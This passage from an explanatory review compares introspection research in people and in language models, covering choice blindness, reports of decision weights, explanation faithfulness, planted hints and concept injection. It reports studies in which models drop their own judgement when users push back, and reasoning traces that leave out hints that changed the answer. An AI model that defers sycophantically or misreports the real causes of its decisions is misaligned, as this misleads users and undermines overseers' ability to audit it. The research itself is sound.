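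The researchers also measured pupils, which widen with surprise and with mental effort. In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, including swaps they didn't report. The Lund group had also found that pupils widened after unreported swaps, though less than after reported ones, and took this as a sign of extra effort without awareness. The pupil measurements can't show whether people were aware of the swaps, because a brain could register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. What people said and remembered afterwards is better evidence that many of them knew about the swaps.

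People were more likely to report a swap if they had been confident in the original choice. Those who were unsure may have hardly formed a preference they could remember, or they may have noticed the swap but seen no point in objecting because they would have been happy with either picture. Grassi and colleagues favour the second explanation, because confidence had no statistically reliable effect on which swaps people picked out later.

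In the Argentine study, people were also less confident in reversed answers than in real ones, even when they did not correct the reversal. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. But the website always placed reversed answers near the middle of the scale, where people may be less confident anyway.

Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer error after the eighth choice, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. When the actor seemed incompetent, 44 per cent of participants reported the next swap, compared with 11 per cent when he seemed competent and 13 per cent when there was no error. The difference had mostly disappeared by the last swap. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a noisy error signal,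 that people report the swap only if the signal passes a threshold, and that people who trust the experimenter set a high threshold.

This affects how to interpret the reasons people gave, as well as the detection rates. People are confabulating only if they believe the reasons they give. Eight of the ten people who never reported a swap of photographs said that they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen, so they knew the reasons weren't their own.

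### People judging AI replies

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran versions of the test on people and language models. AI companies train models partly on people's choices between two replies, and Wu wanted to know how firm those choices are.

The 50 human participants, recruited online, each read 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better reply in each. For four of the 20 choices, the next page showed the rejected reply under a heading that labelled it as the one the participant had picked, with a request to explain why. The page didn't show the other reply or indicate which reply had been A and which B. Participants pointed out only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out.

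Wu then had language models classify the justifications and checked the results by hand.

| What the justification said | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| This isn't the reply I chose | 9.0% |
| Something that fitted the original choice | 34.5% |
| Something that fitted the reply on the screen | 21.0% |
| Something too vague to fit either in particular | 35.5% |

One participant chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But more of the justifications fitted the original choice than the substitute. Wu attributes the ones that fitted the original to implicit memory, though some of those participants may have noticed the swap and explained their actual choice. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, many of them only in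 a questionnaire at the end. So 91 per cent is the rate of not objecting, and the rate of not noticing is probably lower.

### Telling a model it chose the other reply

Wu gave 200 pairs of replies to fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and several DeepSeek and Llama models. Each model picked a reply and explained why. Wu then responded as if the model had picked the other reply, as in "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to say more about that reply's strengths. The model's earlier answer stayed in its context.

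Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent. When a model accepted it, its response could look very human. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first preferred reply B for steering the conversation towards practical steps, but after the false statement it criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

In another condition, the model's first turn contained only the letter of its choice, without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Wu concludes that detection depends on shallow text matching rather than self-monitoring. But the rate rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models detected nearly every false statement with or without the reasoning.

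The letter was still in the context, so DeepSeek-R1 could have corrected the false statement by checking one character. It may have failed to do so because it treated the letter as a slip, or because it had no written argument to defend and so deferred to the user. Its failures therefore don't show that it had lost track of its choice.

A third condition tested deference directly. The user named the model's choice correctly, then said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received this version, the median acceptance rate was 91.4 per cent. This is sycophancy rather than choice blindness, since nobody misled the models about what they had chosen. Switching may also have been easy because many of the pairs were close in quality. Wu's human participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56 per cent of the pairs.

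Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more readily when their preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label. A model can disagree with people and still be confident, so this may not be the same as the link between confidence and detection in people.

### Remembering and rereading

The two procedures differed in what the subject could look up, so the results don't show that most of the models know their own choices better than people do.

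| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changed | The text of the chosen reply | The letter in the user's message |
| Was the original choice still visible? | No | Yes |
| Were both replies still visible? | No | Yes |

Suppose Ben tells Ada that she answered "Sydney" when a quiz asked for the capital of Australia. If her answer sheet is on the table and shows "Canberra", she can correct him by reading it, and so could anyone else in the room. If the sheet is gone, she can try to remember what she wrote. If she can't remember, she can answer the question again and conclude that she would never have written "Sydney".

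Wu's models could read the sheet, and an outsider with the transcript would have caught the false statement just as easily. A correct detection is therefore no evidence of privileged access, or even of a self-model. It also doesn't show that the models lack a self-model, because the task never required one.

To notice the swap, people had to remember their choice or work it out again. Remembering isn't necessarily introspection, since someone who watched them write their answer could remember it too. Working it out again makes more use of a self-model, because they have to judge whether they would have given that answer. This may be another reason people notice more swaps when they feel strongly about the choice.

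A language model's only record of its choice is the context, since its activations from the first turn add nothing it couldn't recompute from the same text. To copy the card trick, an experimenter would therefore have to change the text of the model's own turn. Armstrong and Huang did this by planting answers, and the models tended to stand by them. The closest human case is Hall's clipboard experiment, which also gave people a false record of their own opinions. People still corrected nearly half of those reversals, but they had memories of their original answers, which the models could only try to work out again.

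A fairer test for a model would delete its first turn, leave both replies in view and tell it which one it had chosen, truthfully half the time. If the model objected to the false statements more often than the true ones, it would be able to work out its own choice at least some of the time. The experimenter would then have to show a second model the same statements about the first model's choice. If the second model did equally well, both might only be judging which reply is better.

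## Reporting what drove a decision

A person who remembers what she chose may be wrong about why she chose it. To check her account, researchers need to know the real cause. They can introduce an influence on her choice themselves or estimate what matters to her from many of her choices. These two methods have given very different impressions of how well people know their own reasons, and researchers have now tried both on language models.

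### Cords, stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made the classic case that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. One of its examples was a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to do it a different way. Once they were stuck, he walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

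When Maier asked how they had got the idea, people gave answers such as "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord, and only under persistent questioning. Even they may not have been remembering its effect. Before swinging the cord, Maier gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

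In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that knit and sheerness seem more plausible than position as reasons for liking stockings.

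In the word-priming study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, then did a word-association task in which they had to name, for example, a detergent. Eight of the pairs were chosen to prompt particular answers, as "ocean" and "moon" were for Tide. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of those answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

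Some of the students who denied that the word pair had influenced them were probably right. If 20 students in 100 name Tide after learning "ocean" and "moon", and 10 in 100 name it without learning the pair, then about half of the 20 would have named it anyway. For each answer, Nisbett and Wilson therefore divided the number of students who reported an influence when specifically asked about one by the estimated number the pair had influenced. If students had known what affected them, the ratios would all have been near 100 per cent, but they ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. A ratio of 244 per cent is like 24 students reporting an influence when only 10 were influenced.

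### What outsiders guessed

Nisbett and Wilson also described the word study to people who hadn't taken part and asked how likely each pair was to produce its answer. These observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports, but both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects.

The argument depends mostly on this comparison, because the students' errors wouldn't have matched strangers' guesses if they were random. Students and observers both seem to have asked themselves which words would plausibly bring Tide to mind.

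Comparing reports with observers' guesses is just as important when the reports are correct. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may be right, but anyone could have guessed that, and he may have only made the same guess and quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't there. They propose that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. In Ada's quiz, Ben is the observer.

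Nisbett and Bellows found the same pattern in a study that included both right and wrong reports. Women read a file about a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked the women how each fact had affected their ratings.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
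|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where common knowledge gives the right answer, but so were the observers, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way.

These correlations rest on only five facts each. They also use averages across all the readers, which would hide anything a reader knew about how she differed from the rest. Critics who reanalysed the study argued that it does show some access to mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a planted influence may have been less important than the reason a person gave. They had also looked for situations in which people would be wrong. But their account fits what people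 say about swapped choices. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) found very few differences between the reasons people gave for swapped choices and for real ones.

### Recovering weights from choices

Comparing groups shows what influences people on average. To find out what drives one person's decisions, a researcher can watch her make many choices and estimate how much weight she gives each feature of the options.

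Suppose Ada repeatedly chooses between two flats, A and B. Flats in her town range from 40 to 100 square metres and are between 0 and 20 minutes' walk from the station. A simple model of her choices is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂)))

Here *d*₁ is how much larger flat A is and *d*₂ is how much closer it is to the station, each as a fraction of the full range. The researcher wants to find the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂.

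In some pairs, A is 30 square metres larger and the walk to the station is the same, so *d*₁ is 0.5 and *d*₂ is 0. Ada picks A 73 per cent of the time. The logarithm of her odds, ln(0.73/0.27), is about 1, so 0.5 × *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₁ is 2. In other pairs, A is 30 square metres larger but 10 minutes further from the station, and she picks it only 27 per cent of the time. The logarithm of her odds is now about −1, so 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × *w*₂ = −1 and *w*₂ is 4. Over the ranges of size and walking time she was offered, the walk matters to her twice as much as the size.

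Real experiments vary all the features at once, and a computer finds the weights that best fit the choices. The researcher then asks Ada how much each feature mattered and correlates her answers with the estimated weights. The correlation doesn't depend on how she uses the scale, so answers of 20 for size and 40 for the walk give the same result as 50 and 100.

### People choosing homes and films

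Morris, Carlson and colleagues used this method nearly fifty years after Nisbett and Wilson and reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In each of three studies, they recruited 300 people to make 100 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. After making their choices, participants in all three studies rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

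Many people don't weigh everything up as Ada does, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models of three common shortcuts. A person might decide based on a single attribute, treat all the attributes she cares about as equally important, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40 per cent of participants used the full weighing method. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which may have made people look less self-aware than they were.

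The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding people who relied on one attribute lowered the averages to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People described their method less accurately. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

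These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each of several hundred observers all the choices one participant had made, and paid the observers according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. The participants received no such bonus but still scored higher than the observers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers scored about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films.

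The observers saw the same choices that the computer used to estimate the true weights, so they had all the information they needed. They fell short because people are bad at inferring weights from a hundred tables. But the participants were presumably just as bad at it, so they must have had some other source of knowledge about themselves.

That source could be introspection or something more ordinary, such as memories of looking for a home or a belief like "I hate small rooms". Morris and colleagues think these ordinary sources are unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers weren't more accurate about people with backgrounds similar to their own.

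Participants may also have made up a rule, such as "take the bigger place", and remembered it. Morris and colleagues had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. People who remember a rule they deliberately followed have real knowledge of their own decision, but that knowledge is much easier to get than knowledge that they favour whatever is on the right.

Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people had no reason to think about, whereas Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people had in front of them and were trying to compare. This difference probably explains most of their disagreement. Morris and colleagues suggest adding subtle visual cues known to shift people's choices and seeing whether people can report the effect. That would test both kinds of influence on the same decisions.

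### Models with random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a parallel test on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They made up 100 characters who each faced one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor choosing between refrigerators. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

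The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices for every character, and the researchers estimated the weights behind them as in the example with the flats. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

Next, in fresh conversations, the models had to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without saying what they would choose. Their context contained no earlier choices from which to infer these weights. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the weights the fine-tuned models were using.

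| Model | Before fine-tuning | After learning the preferences | After further training on accurate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first column shows that common sense about condos and refrigerators barely helped. For the last column, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

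The further training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. When the models chose for 100 new characters, using whatever they already believed those characters would like, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Some of the improvement may come from understanding the question better. A model that strongly prefers quiet might at first report +80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80. Training could correct this mistake without teaching the model anything about itself.

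The reports may also be less detailed than a correlation of 0.54 suggests. If weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that reported only the direction of each weight, and got it right 81 per cent of the time, would also score 0.54. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with people, whose best published result was about 0.80, but that figure averages each person's own correlation, while the models' figures pool all the characters. The nearest equivalents in the data from Morris and colleagues are regression slopes of 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films, so the trained models did about as well as people.

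### Could the model be recalling a fact?

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning a model to choose in a certain way might, as a side effect, have taught it to describe itself that way. Singh and colleagues say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input, but they too caution that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens.

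This objection is especially plausible here because the design assigns the preferences to characters. A model could learn from 50 choices that Macbeth likes high ceilings, much as it learned from the play that he is ambitious. It could then use this fact to choose for him and to describe him.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, to look for the source of accurate reports. Early in training, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, made choices that correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to report anything. The smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate when the researchers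 trained all of the models' layers.

The model's reports improved later than its choices, which suggests that a model can have a preference in a form that it can use but not describe. If fine-tuning had stored a fact that the model could both act on and state, the two should have improved together. The model's reports didn't collapse in the same way when it could write a reasoning trace first, perhaps because it could imagine some choices there and draw conclusions from them.

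Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. They measured how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting, and how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. Similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. The groups overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are wrong.

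This is decent evidence that accurate reports draw on the same learned preference as the choices do, rather than on a separate description that happens to be true. But the same overlap would appear if the model used a single fact about the character for both tasks. It could report that fact using only information about the character and his washing machine, just as people who follow Byrne's rule report their beliefs by thinking about the world.

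### Explanations as forecasts

Most explanations aren't lists of weights. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which a second model uses explanations to predict the first, tests ordinary ones. For example, once a model has explained whether a patient has heart disease, the predictor forecasts its verdict on a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It makes one forecast without the explanation and another with it. The score is

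(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, it has removed 6 of a possible 20 points of error and scores 30 per cent.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, from medical diagnoses to moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent. The table compares models' own explanations with those from models in other families that gave the same answer.

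| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage of a model's own explanation was small in every family. An outsider's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what makes these explanations useful is general knowledge about which facts support which answer. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this, but not the remaining tenth, although resemblance may again explain part of it.

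Between about 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong forecast. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Planted hints

Other researchers have tested models' explanations with a method much closer to Maier's. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours option B, and find cases where the hint changes the model's answer. Then they check whether the model mentions the hint's influence in its reasoning trace. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint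 in as few as 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

Young extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including visual patterns and information the model should not have had. How often the models acknowledged a hint's influence varied systematically with their design, their training and the kind of hint.

A low rate doesn't show that models can't report the influence. Plunkett and colleagues point out that these tests measure what a model mentions unprompted, whereas in their own experiment they ask for the weights directly. A model might leave out a hint for the same reason some people didn't mention a swapped photograph. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that hints sway newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

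An explanation can still be useful for prediction when it leaves out something important. Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 loan applications and always explains its decisions by the applicant's income and debts. Those factors account for 970 of the decisions. In the other 30, the applicant's postcode reversed the result, but its explanations leave this out. Someone who relied on them would predict 97 per cent of the decisions correctly. A hint test would give the model a score of zero, because it covers only the 30 cases where the postcode made the difference.

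Both results would be correct. A high predictive score would help someone who wants to know how the model will treat a typical applicant. But an auditor who suspects that the model discriminates by postcode would learn almost nothing from that score, and would have to change the postcodes and see which decisions change.

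## Checking self-reports against altered internal states

Maier knew what had given people the idea of the pendulum because he had set the cord swinging himself. Researchers can similarly change a language model's activations and then ask the model about its state. They know the right answer because they made the change, and the prompt contains no clue to it.

### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey calls his version of this method "concept injection". It uses activation steering, the technique Kumaran and colleagues used to change how often a model abstained.

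Lindsey first needs a direction in the activations that stands for a concept. He gives the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", records its activations just before it replies, and subtracts its average activations for the same prompt with other words. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that is specific to dust. He then adds *v* to the model's activations at one layer while the model answers a different question:

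*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the model's ordinary activations at that layer and *α* is the strength of the injection. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for dust and (1, 1) for other words. Then *v* would be (2, 0), and an injection of strength 2 would add 4 to the first activation and nothing to the second.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey counted a reply as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because steering makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, and it could then infer the injection from its own text.

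Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 per cent. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually missed weaker injections, while stronger ones made the concept take over its replies and eventually turned them into gibberish. Sometimes the model denied an injection that was plainly affecting it, as when it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

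An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it didn't say yes more often. A model might also claim to detect an injection because doing so lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the model still detected 18 per cent of the injections.

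Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's turn and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations at a point before the word, Opus 4.1 apologised less often and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have a similar effect.

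The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the visible text. Lindsey concludes that the model was checking what it had intended to say. But it may only have been checking whether "bread" fitted what came before. An earlier sentence about baking would presumably also make the word look less like an accident.

### Detection without content

A model that reports an injection and names the injected concept may not be able to identify what is in its activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that the model detects only that something is wrong, then names the concept because the injection makes it likely to say that word.

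Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections at its best layer for detection, but named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. The figures for Llama were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm, but only 30 trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama had no injection.

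Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those guesses were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the correct concept was. If the models had partial knowledge of the concept, they should have made near misses, such as "sea" for "river".

Qwen's right guesses also came later than its wrong ones. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply on average, and right ones about 15 words in when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words in when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model says "apple" by default unless the steering has time to push it towards the right word.

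In another experiment, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply. This barely changed how often Qwen detected an injection, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. Stopping the injection early made no significant difference to mentions at layers 20 to 40. That gap weakens the experiment considerably, because their other controls had given the best evidence of real detection at layers 20 to 35. At many other layers, Qwen said yes about as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself.

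Even at the good layers, some of Qwen's detections may come from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. With a strong injection at layer 30, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes 16.3 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than either of these, so the tendency doesn't explain all of its detections.

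Some evidence suggests that models do have access to the content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model denied all but 0.3 per cent of the injections, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9 per cent of them, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

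The model's responses also carried information about which of nine concepts was present. Prompting raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist and affect a model's choice of words without the model recognising them. Still, Pearson-Vogel's result shows that a model's responses can contain some information about the content when steering is not active.

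### Mistaking an odd prompt for an injection

Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections and ask what they are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could pass the test by noticing only that something is unusual.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they altered only the prompt. The prompt began by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it constantly. A model that specifically detects changes to its activations should report no injection in these trials.

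The models often reported an injection on gaslight trials. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", it chose "injection" on 48.5 per cent of gaslight trials, but on only 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection and on no ordinary trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections.

The models may have chosen "injection" because it was the nearest available answer, so Singh and colleagues also offered "prompt manipulation" as an option. Llama 3.1 70B answered one wording of the question as follows.

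| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama chose "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after the gaslight text. But it also chose "prompt manipulation" more often after an injection than after a real manipulation of the prompt. One would expect this if injections made Llama more confident that something was wrong but gave it little information about the cause.

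These results don't settle the matter for Claude, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test because outsiders have no access to its activations. The injections also differed in depth. Lindsey's worked best two thirds of the way through Claude. Singh and colleagues used the layer at which each model detected injections best, and for Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2, very near the input. An injection there may closely resemble a change to the text.

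### Why privileged access isn't enough

Concept injection clearly involves privileged access, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues argue that it can still fall short of introspection in the strong sense. Suppose that injections make a model's activations larger overall, and that the model contains a rule:

If ‖*h*‖ > *θ*, say "my activations were altered."

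Here ‖*h*‖ is the overall size of the activations and *θ* is a fixed threshold. The rule could detect injections very reliably, and nobody could do as well from the text alone. But the model wouldn't need to represent its activations as unusual, because a large ‖*h*‖ would trigger the sentence directly. Singh and colleagues compare this to a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms. Calling the bend a representation of temperature adds little unless something uses it to stand for the temperature.

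Measuring accuracy can't show whether a model uses such a rule or a real monitor, since both would give the same reports. Research on human confidence has the same problem, because first-order and second-order accounts can predict the same ratings. Even a model that could tell injections from odd prompts might just be using two rules. A model with a real monitor, on the other hand, might fail to tell them apart, because the monitor could represent a thought correctly without representing where it came from.

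Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence about how the model uses the signal. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. Experimenters should also be able to separate the signal from its usual trigger, for example by making the activations large without injecting a concept, or by injecting a concept without making them large.

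*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) comes close to the last of these tests. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text and asked the model which one. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers injected random directions of the same size, accuracy stayed below chance. Lindsey had also found that Claude rarely detected random directions, even when they were much larger than the concept directions.

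This counts against a rule based on size alone, but a more complicated rule is still possible. Lindsey suggests that models may detect activations that are unexpected in context, perhaps only along certain directions. That would fit *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), in which Gemma 3 27B detected some concepts much more readily than others. It detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32 per cent of the time and the rest less often. A set of detectors for familiar concepts could also explain how a model notices a change without identifying the concept, if they all fed into one signal that something was wrong.

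### Predicting labels computed from activations

Researchers can also measure a model's activations without altering them and see whether the model learns to report the measurements. The idea comes from biofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own bodily signals and learn to regulate them. Neurofeedback is biofeedback that uses brain signals. For instance, a woman might look at pictures of spiders while a computer turns her brain activity into a fear score, which she tries to lower using any mental strategy she likes.

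Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this for language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They used short first-person sentences about good or bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations and measured how far the average pointed along a chosen direction. They labelled sentences on one side of a cut-off 1 and the rest 0. The model saw a series of sentences with their labels, then had to predict the label of a new one.

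One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, which often have no obvious meaning. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples. It was most accurate on the moral direction, and more accurate on the earlier principal components than on the later ones. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

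The labels are computed from Llama's activations, but those activations depend on the sentences. If Ben saw that the kind sentences had 1s and the cruel ones had 0s, he could predict the next label without knowing anything about Llama. To test whether Llama was doing the same, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction. The new direction was still computed from Llama's activations, but it no longer corresponded to morality. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always guessing the more common label.

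For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the initial representations of the words, before any layer of the model had processed them. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat Llama, so success on the original task is not evidence of privileged access. The test with shuffled labels is less conclusive evidence that models lack such access, because tracking an arbitrary direction is of little use to a model.

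*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used more interesting labels. The researchers gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as a claim that an artist who worked in Paris had worked in London. They measured how strongly the true and false answers each showed up in the activations, sorted the results into three classes, and had the models predict the class. Singh and colleagues gave classifiers only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome".

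| Model and answer | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from 450 examples, while the models saw 30. But the comparison shows that the names alone contain enough information to do this well, perhaps because the names indicate how familiar each fact is.

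The original researchers also injected a representation of the false answer while leaving the text unchanged, and the models' reports shifted accordingly. This is better evidence than accuracy, because the text can't explain the shift. Singh and colleagues reply that a model judging how familiar the names are would also change its report if someone altered its representation of a name. The injection would then have changed what the model was thinking about, even though the model wasn't monitoring its thoughts.

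### Controlling activations through feedback

Li and colleagues also asked models to write a new sentence that would get a particular label, and the models' activations shifted toward that label. This test has the same weakness, because a model can raise its score on the moral direction just by writing something kind.

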